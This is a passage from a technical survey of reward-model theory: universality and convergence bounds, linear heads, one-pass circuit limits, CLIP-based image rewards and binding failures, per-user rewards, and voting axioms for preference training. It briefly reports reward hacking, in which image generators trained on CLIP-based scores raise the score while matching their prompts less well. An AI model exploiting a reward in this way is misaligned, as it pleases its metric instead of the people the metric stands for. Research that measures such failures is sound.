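The theorem also bounds only the average error over a region. Texts up to a fixed length correspond to finitely many points, which have no volume, so an approximation could have a tiny average error and still be wrong on every text. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (Abbasi and Hooshmand, 2025) surveys later theorems that bound the error at every point. Under these theorems, transformers can approximate any given reward on all of these texts, because some continuous function matches the reward on a finite set of distinct points. The survey also covers universality proofs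 for transformers with sparse attention and for those with a single attention layer.

In these results, the network still depends on the length $n$. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026), in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, prove that one causal transformer can work at all lengths, but only if longer sequences are finer samples of the same kind of smooth curve. Neighbouring vectors must therefore get closer together as the sequence gets longer. They found this regularity in physical measurements but not in the input embeddings of text, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a reward model that reads ever longer texts.

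How a model encodes position also affects what it can represent. Many language models use position only when computing attention scores. In a text that repeats one token, attention then averages identical vectors, so the weights don't affect the result. Such a reward model would give "ha" the same reward whether it appeared three times or three hundred times. Furuya and colleagues prove that such a transformer can be wrong by at least one half when it estimates how far through the text a token is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A special token at the start of the text, which many models have, avoids this problem at bounded lengths. When attention averages evenly over $i$ tokens, the special token has weight $1/i$, so $i$ can be recovered from the average.

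All these theorems assume exact arithmetic. In *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, Park, Park and Hwang (2026) study transformers that round after every operation, as real ones do. Without position vectors, an exact transformer can represent only functions that treat all orderings of the input alike. Park and colleagues show that rounded transformers can represent all of these functions when the input length is bounded, but not when it is large. Their proof uses the fact that repeatedly adding the same number can stop changing the sum. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, a running sum of ones stops at 256 because 257 rounds down to 256. In 32-bit arithmetic, it stops at 16,777,216. Rounding also lets transformers without position vectors represent some functions that depend on token order, because the order of the terms can change a rounded sum.

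### How fast the error shrinks

Universality puts no limit on size. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, derive explicit rates for feedforward networks. They represent a prompt as a point with $d$ coordinates and assume a finite set of possible responses. The reward has smoothness $\beta$, which is roughly the number of times we can differentiate it. If the network's width and depth grow in proportion to $M_1$ and $M_2$, apart from logarithmic factors, the approximation error is at most a constant times

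$$(M_1M_2)^{-2\beta/d}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, halving this bound requires multiplying $M_1M_2$ by 32 when $d = 10$ and by about $10^{616}$ when $d = 4{,}096$.

The amount of data needed grows similarly. With $N$ comparisons, the squared error in the learned reward is at most of order $N^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$, again up to logarithmic factors. For $\beta = 1$ and $d = 10$, halving that bound takes 4,096 times as many comparisons.

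Luo and colleagues also bound the regret, the average reward lost by choosing the response that the model ranks first. If annotators nearly always clearly favour the best response, the bound shrinks about as fast as the squared error. Without this assumption, the bound shrinks only as fast as the cube root of the squared error, and halving it takes about 69 billion times as many comparisons.

The theorem requires the comparisons to connect all possible responses, with no part of the set nearly cut off from the rest. Free text can't meet this condition, because almost none of the possible responses appear in any comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) start from this problem in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*. A dataset for reward modelling typically has $N$ prompt-response pairs and only $N/2$ comparisons, with each pair appearing once, whereas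 one public ranking of chatbots had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models. Estimating a separate reward for every pair would take at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons. A reward model can manage with fewer because it computes all its rewards from shared features.

Sun and colleagues assume a fixed, known encoder that turns each prompt-response pair into a vector of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. The true reward must be a function of this vector, and a feedforward network learns that function from $n$ comparisons. Apart from factors for depth and logarithms, the error in the predicted preference probabilities, measured by a truncated form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most of order

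$$n^{-\frac{(1+\gamma)\beta}{(1+\gamma)\beta + d}}.$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is larger when very one-sided comparisons are rarer. With $\beta = \gamma = 1$ and $d = 10$, the rate is $n^{-1/6}$, so halving the bound takes 64 times as much data. With $d = 4{,}096$, halving it takes $2^{2049}$ times as much. The theorem also assumes that most of the network's weights are zero, that none exceeds 1 in absolute value, and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss.

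An error in the preference probability $p$ becomes an error about $1/(p(1-p))$ times as large in the reward difference. This factor is 4 when $p = 0.5$ and about 101 when $p = 0.99$, so comparisons between responses with similar rewards determine the rewards most precisely. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) summarise the result as convergence to the true reward up to an additive constant in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, an earlier and fuller version of the work. They also allow comparisons across prompts, which would make this constant the same for every prompt.

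Neither analysis covers the training of a whole transformer. Furuya and colleagues do give a bound for transformers, under their smoothness conditions and assuming that training finds the best fit to the data. The error after $N$ sequences is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\log\log N}{\log N}\right)^{\beta/(d+2)},$$

where $d$ is now the dimension of a token's vector. With $\beta = 1$ and $d = 2$, going from a million sequences to a million million lowers this expression from 0.66 to 0.59.

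Developers train useful reward models on far less data than these bounds would require. The bounds assume little about the reward except that it is smooth, so the rewards that models learn in practice presumably have much more structure. For example, they may depend on only a few features that the language model already computes.

### Frozen features with a linear head

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and train only what sits on top of it. Sun and colleagues computed the vectors once with Gemma 2B, a small language model, then trained three-layer networks and decision-tree models on them. They planned to release the vectors, which would let anyone repeat their more than 12,000 runs without a graphics processor.

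The most restrictive version trains only a linear head. If $\Psi(x,y)$ is the frozen feature vector, the log-odds of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ are

$$w^{\top}\big(\Psi(x,y_1) - \Psi(x,y_2)\big).$$

Sun and colleagues note that fitting $w$ is then ordinary logistic regression on differences between feature vectors, a form of the Bradley-Terry model that dates from 1973. Two responses with the same features always get the same reward. When the features differ, the head can use only a weighted sum of the differences.

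Suppose users want formal answers to formal questions and casual answers to casual ones. Let $p$ be 1 for a formal prompt and −1 for a casual one, and let $q$ do the same for the response. The reward we want is $pq$. If the frozen features are just $p$ and $q$, the reward is $w_1p + w_2q$. A formal response then scores $2w_2$ higher than a casual one for every prompt, so the head can't favour different styles for different prompts. If the encoder has a feature equal to $pq$, the head can represent the reward we want.

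A nonlinear network on top of the frozen features could compute $pq$ from $p$ and $q$, but it could not recover a distinction that the encoder has discarded. Fine-tuning the encoder can restore it, although richer features have a drawback when raters disagree.

With frozen features, each coordinate of $\Psi$ gives a fixed table of values for prompts and responses, and the reward table is a weighted sum of these tables, which can have any rank. The hidden width limits the range of reward functions available because there is only one weight to choose per coordinate.

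Thomas Cover's 1965 formula shows how restrictive this is. If the feature differences of $M$ comparisons are in general position, meaning that they have no accidental linear dependencies, a linear head on $D$ features can match every possible set of choices when $M \le D$ and exactly half of them when $M = 2D$. With 4,096 features, it can match every set of choices on 4,096 comparisons, half on 8,192, and fewer than one in $10^{70}$ on 10,000. Real preferences are much more regular than random choices, so a linear head can still do well if the features line up with what people care about. If they don't, an approximation error remains. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier guarantees for reward models mostly neglected this error.

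### What one pass can compute

Fine-tuning the whole model changes the features but not the number of layers. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey what transformers with a fixed number of layers can compute as texts get longer. In their setup, a transformer accepts or rejects a text using the same scalar head as a reward model, followed by a sigmoid and a cut-off at one half. The results therefore apply to a reward model whenever correct responses must score above some cut-off and incorrect ones below it.

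The survey compares transformers with circuits built from logic gates. A circuit of fixed depth can do many operations at once but only a fixed number in sequence, and the same is true of one pass through a transformer. If the precision of the transformer's numbers grows with the logarithm of the text's length, the matching circuits contain AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, and form the class TC⁰. If the precision stays constant, the circuits have no majority gates and form the smaller class AC⁰. Circuits in AC⁰ cannot decide whether a long string of bits contains an even number of ones. So if the number of possible features keeps growing, a reward model with fixed depth and constant precision can't apply the rule that a response needs an even number of the named features.

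The circuit results are consistent with universality because they apply to networks whose depth and precision stay fixed as the text grows. The universality theorems for general sequences instead fix the length of the text and let the network be as large as the target function requires.

With logarithmic precision, transformers are limited on tasks that seem to need many sequential steps. For example, a prompt might list thousands of swaps among five cups, and the response might state their final order. Checking that answer is NC¹-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹. Unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, no transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can check such answers in one pass for lists of every length.

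Limits that don't depend on an assumption like this are hard to prove. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that proving a limit for transformers without a causal mask would also prove a new limit for a class of circuits that some standard proof techniques cannot handle. They add that unmasked transformers are strictly more powerful than causal ones in a single pass. A reward model built from an ordinary language model is causal, so it is the weaker kind.

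The response may contain the missing steps. If it lists the order of the cups after every swap, the reward model only has to check that each line follows from the one before, and it can check all the lines in parallel in one pass. Fixed depth is therefore a greater obstacle when a response gives only a final answer. The labels for a process reward model attach to the individual steps of the working.

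### Judges that reason before scoring

A language model used as a judge can also write out its working before it gives a verdict. Lambert describes the common set-up, in which the model is prompted to compare two responses, give a short explanation and then name the better one or declare a tie. Each token the judge writes becomes part of its input, so a judge that writes 1,000 tokens runs about 1,000 forward passes in sequence. In the cups example, it could record the order after each swap and do one easy step at a time.

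Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with such intermediate tokens are strictly more powerful than transformers without them. The gain depends on how the number of tokens grows with the length of the input. If that number can grow polynomially with the length, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. An explanation of fixed length adds only a fixed number of passes, so it doesn't remove the limit for long inputs.

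Despite this extra power, Lambert reports that judges tend to score below existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. That doesn't conflict with the theory, which concerns what a transformer could compute with suitable weights. Developers usually train scalar reward models directly on human comparisons, while a prompted judge may have had no such training. The theory also predicts an advantage only where the verdict depends on a long chain of steps, which many everyday comparisons between chatbot answers don't require. When a judge reads both responses side by side, which a scalar model doesn't do, the difference in benchmark scores can't isolate the effect of the written reasoning.

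Generating a written answer also takes longer. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives a typical delay of 0.5 to 5 seconds, compared with 10 to 70 milliseconds for specialised models that decide in one or a few passes, and estimates that generation can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision. These rough ranges vary with model size, text length and hardware, but a difference this large matters in reinforcement learning, where the reward model may have to score millions of responses.

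### Does universality matter if training finds something else?

Even if all the theorems hold, their relevance is open to doubt, because training may not find the good weights. Abbasi and Hooshmand write that universality guarantees often don't cover optimisation, and Furuya and colleagues describe their universality results as guarantees of expressivity, not of learning. The convergence theorems for reward models don't show that training finds good weights either, because Luo and colleagues leave optimisation out of their analysis and Sun and colleagues assume that training nearly succeeds.

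A joint encoder can apply the even-number rule to 25 features, for example, but gradual training gets almost no signal about how to learn it. If the features are independent and equally likely to be present or absent, knowing any 24 of them still leaves a 50% chance of either answer, so a model that has learned part of the rule predicts no better than one that has learned none of it.

Luo and colleagues found a milder version of the gap in simulations. They trained networks of many sizes on 16,384 comparisons, with ten input coordinates and two possible responses. Regret at first fell with network size, as approximation error fell. Beyond a certain size it rose again, although the larger networks could represent everything the smaller ones could. A wide range of intermediate sizes came close to the minimum regret.

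Universality can't show that a particular reward model is accurate, but it does help diagnose errors. If a standard reward model gives the wrong rewards, a developer should check the training data, whether the encoder was frozen, and whether the task needs more steps than one pass allows. The width of the model's last hidden vector doesn't cause these errors in the way that a two-tower scorer's embedding dimension might.

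## Reward models that do use an inner product: image-text and per-user scorers

Two families of reward models take an inner product of separately computed vectors, so the limits on rank and margin apply to them directly. Many reward models for image generators use one vector for the prompt and one for the image, while personalised reward models use one for the user and one for the response.

### CLIP similarity as a reward

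CLIP's training pulls the vectors of matching captions and pictures together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. To use CLIP as a reward, a developer runs the prompt $x$ through its text encoder $t$ and the generated picture $y$ through its image encoder $i$, scales both vectors to length one, and takes their inner product:

$$r(x,y) = \langle t(x), i(y) \rangle.$$

This reward is the cosine of the angle between the prompt's vector and the image's vector. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trains image generators on it, among other rewards. With 512 dimensions, a common size for CLIP, the table of rewards for prompts and images has rank at most 512. The image encoder also runs without the prompt, so its vector has to record every detail that some prompt might mention.

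PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between pictures. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) reports training data of more than 500,000 generated pictures for PickScore and 798,000 choices for HPSv2. Fine-tuning changes the vectors, but the score is still an inner product of one vector for the text and one for the picture.

These rewards are still in use. *AR-GRPO* (2025) trained image generators on CLIP and HPSv2 scores, and *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) compared CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2.1 as rewards. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (November 2026) targeted PickScore and CLIPScore, which is based on CLIP's cosine similarity.

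Image reward models increasingly process the prompt and the image together. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to take a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) and replace its output layer with one that returns a score. Such models take more computation to run. Those that give their assessment as text often can't pass a gradient back to the image generator, which some training methods require.

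Robotics has moved further from the two-tower design. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) surveys 114 reward models for robots. Early ones such as VLM-RM and RoboCLIP score how well a camera image or a video matches a description of the task. Recent ones such as Robometer are vision-language models trained on both successful and failed attempts. *RoboReward* (2026) introduced another such model, which was the most accurate of 22 on the paper's benchmark of real robot videos. Some newer designs still compute image and text features separately but feed both into a small trained head.

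| Reward | How it reads its inputs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | separately | cosine similarity |
| PickScore, HPSv2 | separately | the same, after fine-tuning on human choices |
| ImageReward | together, by attention between text and picture | one number |
| VQAScore | together | probability of "yes" when asked if the picture shows the text |
| VLM-RM, RoboCLIP (robots) | separately | similarity of image or video to the task |
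| RoboReward (robots) | together | a grade from 1 to 5 |
| Robometer (robots) | together | progress, success and a preference |

### A red car and a blue dog

The best-known failure of CLIP-type models concerns which property belongs to which object. For a picture of a red car next to a blue dog, they often score "a blue car and a red dog" nearly as high as the correct caption, and sometimes higher. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, measures this with the binding margin

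$$M = \langle i(I),\, t(c) - t(c') \rangle,$$

where $I$ is the picture, $c$ the correct caption and $c'$ the swapped one. The model ranks the captions correctly when $M$ is positive.

An encoder that adds up one vector per word gives both captions the same vector, because they contain the same words, so its margin is zero. But a model that scores with an inner product can use a text encoder that tells the captions apart. Suppose the encoder multiplies the vectors of each colour and its object coordinate by coordinate, and then adds the products. Let "car" and "red" both have the vector (1, 1), and "dog" and "blue" both have (1, −1). "Red car" and "blue dog" are then both (1, 1), which add up to (2, 2). "Blue car" and "red dog" are both (1, −1), which add up to (2, −2). If the picture has the same vector as its correct caption, and all vectors are scaled to length one, the correct caption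 scores 1 and the swapped caption scores 0.

*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that no CLIP-type model can meet a set of natural conditions at once. Lo shows that a precise version of those conditions can be met. For each picture, the model must score the picture's own caption above the caption of any other scene, and the name of every object in the picture above the name of every object not in it. For pictures of up to $k$ objects, $2k$ dimensions are enough, by the same geometry that ranks $k$ relevant documents first. CLIP's 512 dimensions would therefore be enough for pictures of up to 256 objects.

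That result guarantees a positive margin, but the margin could be tiny. To get a larger one, Lo gives every object and every colour a random vector of 1s and −1s, and multiplies and adds them as in the example. The margin is then close to $2/k$. In 4,096 dimensions, Lo measured margins of 0.9995 for two objects, 0.4999 for four and 0.2493 for eight. The number of dimensions needed grows with the square of $k$, but only with the logarithm of the number of objects and colours. With this method, a picture of a red car scores no higher with "car" than with "boat", because the product of two random vectors looks unrelated to either. Adding each object's own vector to the sum fixes this but halves the margin.

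#### Why training hardly favours it

Lo attributes the failure to the usual training loss, which barely changes when a model ignores which colour goes with which object. Lo analyses a simplified version in which each training example has a picture, its caption and one wrong caption. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the correct caption's score minus the wrong caption's score. The probability that the wrong caption is the swapped version of the correct one is $\pi$, and the probability that a randomly drawn wrong caption contains the same words as the correct one is $\pi'$.

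Take any scorer, and replace its score for each caption with the average over all captions that contain the same words. The new scorer can't tell a caption from its swap. When the wrong caption has the same words as the correct one, the new scorer's loss is $\log 2$, so it has risen by at most that much. For any other wrong caption, averaging moves each score by at most $R$, the largest difference between captions with the same words. If the original lead was at least $\Delta$, the new lead is at least $\Delta - 2R$. The average loss therefore rises by at most

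$$(\pi + \pi')\log 2 + e^{-(\Delta-2R)}.$$

If one wrong caption in 10,000 has the same words as the correct one but pairs them differently, and all the others are easy to reject, ignoring the pairing adds less than 0.0001 to the loss. Getting every pairing backwards raises the loss above the correct scorer's by only about 0.0001 times the average margin.

This bound is informative only if the scorer separates captions with different words by much more than $2R$. It also covers one wrong caption at a time, whereas CLIP compares each picture with a batch of them. The bound doesn't depend on the architecture, so training a joint encoder on the same data would provide the same weak incentive. The scorer with the lowest possible loss still gets the pairing right, so the bound doesn't show that training must fail. Lo reports an earlier experiment in which increasing the share of swapped captions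 from 0 to 1 raised accuracy on swaps only from 62% to 70%.

#### Nested descriptions

Captions can also nest one description inside another, as in "a man holding a photo of a woman with a red bag". Lo analyses encoders that build a phrase's vector from the vectors of its $b$ parts. They multiply each part by a vector of 1s and −1s for its position, add the results, and rescale the sum to length one. Swapping two of the innermost parts lowers the cosine similarity between the old and new versions of their phrase from 1 to $1-2/b$. At each further level, the changed part is one of $b$, so the drop shrinks by a factor of $b$. With $D$ levels of nesting the margin is

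$$m(D) = 2b^{-D}.$$

For phrases with two parts, this gives margins of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for the first four levels. The margin is useful only while it exceeds the accidental overlap between unrelated vectors, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ in $N$ dimensions. Lo sets the threshold at $10/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.44 for 512 dimensions, so such an encoder can handle two levels when $b = 2$ and one when $b = 3$. Each additional level requires $b^2$ times as many dimensions.

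The exact formula assumes that unrelated vectors are perfectly perpendicular, which is true only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. Lo's version for finite dimensions needs new random position vectors at every level and relies on one estimate that Lo states without a full proof. Both versions apply only to encoders that combine phrases in this way. Other encoders could memorise well-separated vectors for any finite list of nested captions.

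#### Measurements on 18 models

Since the picture's vector has length one, the binding margin can't exceed the distance $d$ between the two captions' vectors. Lo derives a further ceiling from the demand that captions about the same things should have similar vectors. Suppose both captions have cosine similarity at least $1-\delta$ with a neutral caption such as "a photo of a car and a dog, red and blue". Each is then within $\sqrt{2\delta}$ of the neutral caption, so

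$$M \le d \le 2\sqrt{2\delta}.$$

This holds for every image encoder and every number of dimensions, provided the neutral caption contains no information about the pairing. Lo measured $d$ and $\delta$ for the text encoders of 18 models on 675 combinations of two objects and two colours. For one of the original CLIP models, $d$ was 0.237 and the ceiling was 0.936, so the model used 25% of the available distance. All 18 models used between 25% and 35%. NegCLIP, a model fine-tuned on swapped captions, used the most. The need to keep similar captions close together therefore doesn't explain these failures.

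Lo also compared $d$ with accuracy on SugarCrepe, a benchmark in which a model chooses between a correct caption and a slightly altered one. The figures below are averages over 14 of the models.

| Alteration | Average $d$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 0.266 | 64.9% |
| Two attributes swapped | 0.305 | 68.4% |
| Relation replaced | 0.339 | 70.1% |
| Attribute replaced | 0.410 | 82.8% |
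| Object replaced | 0.490 | 92.9% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99, but it comes from only five points, and replacing a word differs from swapping two in ways other than $d$. The individual items are better evidence, and accuracy on them rose steadily from 58% for the tenth with the smallest $d$ to 93% for the tenth with the largest. Across models, average $d$ hardly predicted accuracy (correlation 0.07). Two fine-tuned models reached 85% and 87% with values of $d$ close to that of the original CLIP model, which scored 78%. The margin can be small even when $d$ is large, because $d$ only limits how large the margin can be.

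*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the failure to a mismatch between CLIP's two encoders. A linear classifier can recover which attribute belongs to which object from either the text vector or the image vector alone. Applying a linear map to the text vectors improved the matching without changing either encoder. The corrected score is still an inner product in the same number of dimensions, so the limit on rank did not cause the failure.

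### What an image generator would learn

Lo's margin compares two captions for one picture, whereas a generator receives one prompt and has to choose between pictures. The two are closely related. Let $I$ show the red car and blue dog, let $I'$ show the swapped scene, and let $c$ and $c'$ be their captions. The reward that the generator gains by producing the right picture, added up over both prompts, is

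$$\big[r(c,I) - r(c,I')\big] + \big[r(c',I') - r(c',I)\big] = M(I) + M(I'),$$

where $M(I)$ and $M(I')$ are the binding margins of the two pictures. If the margins are close to zero, a generator gains almost nothing on average by putting the colours on the right objects, and any change of style that raises the reward by more will outweigh it. If the text encoder ignores the pairing completely, every picture gets the same reward for both prompts. The highest-scoring picture is then the same for both, and it must be wrong for at least one. If the margins are negative, training would teach the generator to swap the colours.

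Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro-1B on HPS, a CLIP-based preference score. The HPS reward and a separate aesthetic score rose, but two measures of whether the pictures matched their prompts fell, and the colours became over-saturated. On another benchmark, however, consistency with the prompt rose from 0.242 to 0.296, compared with 0.321 for a generator trained on a vision-language model's judgements. In *Direct Trajectory Optimization*, a method that optimised CLIPScore also achieved the best VQAScore on all three image generators tested. So a two-tower reward can improve the general match between prompt and picture even if it does little for swapped colours.

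*AR-GRPO* tried to limit exploitation of the CLIP and HPSv2 rewards by adding versions rounded to three levels. Such coarse rounding would also hide most small binding margins, but the training kept the original scores too.

A model that processes both inputs together can make these distinctions, but it may still miss them after training. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had visible distortions, such as duplicated limbs. With ties counted as half, HPS preferred the clean picture in 53% of pairs and ImageReward in 68%. A fine-tuned vision-language model reached 56%, because it gave both pictures the same score in 149 pairs.

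Models that evaluate robot videos have a similar problem when a robot puts the right object in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. General-purpose vision-language models were far more likely than usual to lower their estimates of progress after a robot dropped something, but barely more likely after it put something in the wrong place. Specialised reward models did better, but none caught more than half of the misplacements.

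### A vector for each user

A reward meant to reflect individual tastes needs the user as an input. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, define the reward of user $h$ as

$$r_h(x,y) = \langle \varphi(x,y),\, w_h \rangle.$$

A language model reads the prompt and response together and outputs $d$ numbers $\varphi(x,y)$, called reward features. The vector $w_h$ records how much user $h$ likes or dislikes each feature, and the user's reward is the inner product of $w_h$ and $\varphi(x,y)$. For a single user, this is an ordinary reward model with a linear head. The rank limit applies to the table of rewards with a row for each user and a column for each prompt-response pair. Its rank is at most $d$ because each entry is an inner product of two vectors of length $d$.

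Suppose the two features are detail and humour. Four responses to one prompt have the feature values A = (5, 0), B = (0, 5), C = (4, 4) and D = (3, 3).

| User | Weights | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0) | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | (0, 1) | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Cleo | (1, 1) | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Cleo's row is the sum of Ana's and Ben's, so the rank is 2. D's features are the average of A's, B's and C's, so every user's score for D is the average of their scores for A, B and C. No user can rank D first or last, whatever weights we choose, even negative ones.

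Someone who wants moderate detail and moderate humour might well prefer D. Adding a third feature, equal to the sum of the squares of the other two, lets the model represent this preference, because a user's reward can then fall with squared distance from an ideal response. A user whose ideal is (3, 3) has the weights (6, 6, −1). For this user, the four responses score 5, 5, 16 and 18, so D ranks first.

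Two features also allow few rankings overall. For each pair of responses, the weights that make a user indifferent between them form a line through the origin. With ten responses, at most 45 such lines cut the plane of weights into at most 90 sectors, each with its own ranking, out of 3,628,800 possible rankings.

#### Related designs

Other researchers proposed nearly the same model at about the same time. *LoRe* (2025) writes the table of users and responses as a product of user weights and a small set of basis rewards, and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) gives each user a weighted sum of base reward functions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a version of LoRe that computes the basis rewards linearly from an existing reward model's frozen features. In that version, each user's reward has both the rank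 limit and the limits of a linear head on frozen features.

LoRe also requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. It can still represent users with opposite tastes, because the basis can include both a reward and its negative. More generally, any bounded set of points in $d$ dimensions fits inside a large enough simplex with $d+1$ corners, so the restriction requires at most one extra basis reward. However, the basis rewards may have to be large, and LoRe penalises movement far from a fixed starting direction.

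#### Experiments

Barreto and colleagues tested their model with artificial users on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs of responses. They computed 13 properties of each response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and each user either liked or disliked each property. This allows 8,192 different users, whose reward table has rank at most 13. The model learned its own features from the users' choices, without access to the 13 properties.

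Adapting the model to a new user meant fitting only that user's weights while keeping the features fixed. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, a model with 32 features predicted about 70% of their choices. A single reward model for everyone did worse, and refitting its final layer for each user barely helped. It had apparently not learned the features on which users differed, because it was trained without information about who made each choice. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the ten comparisons in their prompt, did no better than chance.

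The results were most robust with 32 or more features, although 13 would be enough to represent these users exactly. The extra features may make up for imperfect learning. The artificial users also suit the model because their tastes were constructed as weighted sums of a few features. In a less favourable test, which used eight or ten existing reward models as the users and held out one at a time, the model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

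Barreto and colleagues also bound the difference between training loss and loss on new users. The bound falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of raters, but more comparisons from the same raters can't reduce it below a fixed level. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a new rater.

### One linear reward for many voters

Most systems use a single reward for everyone, so training has to combine the users' preferences. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem when each voter's reward is linear in fixed features and the shared reward must be linear too. With $d$ features and $m$ responses, the shared reward can produce at most $m^{O(d)}$ of the $m!$ possible rankings.

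Ge and colleagues consider two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter prefers one response to another, the shared reward does too. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a linear reward can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the shared reward gives that ranking. They prove that Bradley-Terry training can violate both requirements, even if every voter compares every pair and training reaches the lowest possible loss.

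The counterexample to Pareto optimality uses three responses at $a = (2,1)$, $b = (1,1)$ and $c = (0,0)$. Two voters have weights (1, 1), so they rank $a$ above $b$ above $c$. A third has weights (−1, 0) and the opposite ranking. The gaps between $a$ and $b$ and between $b$ and $c$ enter the loss in the same way, so the best reward puts $b$ halfway between the other two. Only weights that are multiples of (1, 0) do this, and the best multiple is about 0.47.

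We now add a near-copy of each response, with the copy of $c$ at (−0.01, 0.02). If all the shifts are small, the best weights stay close to (0.47, 0). Every voter prefers the copy of $c$ to $c$ by 0.01 in their own reward, but the shared reward is about 0.005 lower for the copy.

The gap is tiny, but it could mislead a policy badly. Moving a response's features in the direction (1, −2) raises the shared reward and lowers every voter's reward. Because all the rewards are linear, this holds over any distance, so a language model that could keep moving in that direction would keep gaining reward while every voter liked its responses less.

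A linear reward that respects Pareto optimality always exists, because any voter's own weights define one. The failure therefore comes from the training loss combined with the restriction to linear rewards. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains that when voters disagree, large differences in reward raise the loss, which limits the size of the weights. Frequent comparisons and comparisons between very different responses then have the most influence on the weights.

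They show the same effect with one voter and weights of fixed length. A voter with weights (0.5, 1) scores responses at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1) as 0.5, 0 and 0.05. The weights of length one with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss are about (0.998, 0.055). These weights give scores of 0.998, 0 and −0.094, which puts the last two in the wrong order.

Richer reward functions on the same features don't necessarily guarantee Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree $p$, using $p(p+1)+2$ responses and three voters. They also prove that it can fail for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, under suitable limits on the size of the weights. Each counterexample is for a class of fixed size, so a larger class may avoid it. If the rewards of all compared responses can vary freely and voters compare every pair, Bradley-Terry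 training ranks the responses by Borda count, a classical voting rule that satisfies Pareto optimality but not majority consistency. A fully fine-tuned joint encoder that can fit any rewards for the responses in its data would thus avoid the Pareto failure on those responses, while a linear head on frozen features might not.

Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. Pareto optimality matters more in this setting, because a few principles all agree on a comparison much more often than thousands of people do. They prove that, under some further assumptions, linear rewards regain Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and all have the same length. Majority consistency can still fail. Real datasets aren't this uniform, but developers could make them more so by choosing or reweighting comparisons.

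Ge and colleagues instead replace the loss with a voting rule that satisfies both requirements. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates these requirements less often than linear Bradley-Terry training does on both synthetic and real preferences.

### Several objectives with one set of vectors

Some systems keep their objectives separate so that operators can reweight them after training. *Embedding Subspace Partitioning for Dynamic Multi-Objective Retrieval* (Zhang, Leung and colleagues, 2026) studies this for job recommendations at LinkedIn, where relevance to the user may conflict with revenue.

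Suppose there are $k$ objectives, each with its own score table of rank $r$, and the system stores one vector of length $d$ for each item. The query's vector can change with the objective. Every row of every table is then a combination of the same $d$ rows, so $d$ must be at least the dimension of the space that all the tables' rows span together. If the tables have a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of their dimensions in common and are otherwise perpendicular, this gives

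$$d \ge r\,\big(1 + (k-1)\varepsilon\big).$$

Five objectives of rank 100 with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ require at least 220 dimensions. Giving each objective its own block of coordinates would use 500 dimensions, but it works regardless of how the objectives overlap.

Zhang and colleagues state the bound differently, for a single score table that must be close to every objective's table at once. Strongly conflicting objectives make that impossible in any dimension. Two tables of equal size with perpendicular rows are $\sqrt{2}$ times that size apart, so every table has a relative error of at least about 0.71 on one of them. The bound is more useful when the query's vector can change, as it can in their system, which gives each objective a block of coordinates and adds the blocks' inner products with adjustable weights.

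The same reasoning applies to image generators trained on a sum of CLIP and HPSv2 scores. That sum is itself a two-tower score, in which each tower concatenates the corresponding vectors from the two models, so its rank is at most the sum of the two models' embedding dimensions.

Objectives can need very different numbers of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues found that, on web search data, matching a query to the right named entity took only 32 of 1,024 dimensions, while general relevance took about 750. On LinkedIn's job platform, changing only the weights of a trained model for seven days raised revenue by 4.0% and job applications by 3.95%.

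## What preferences a single score can express

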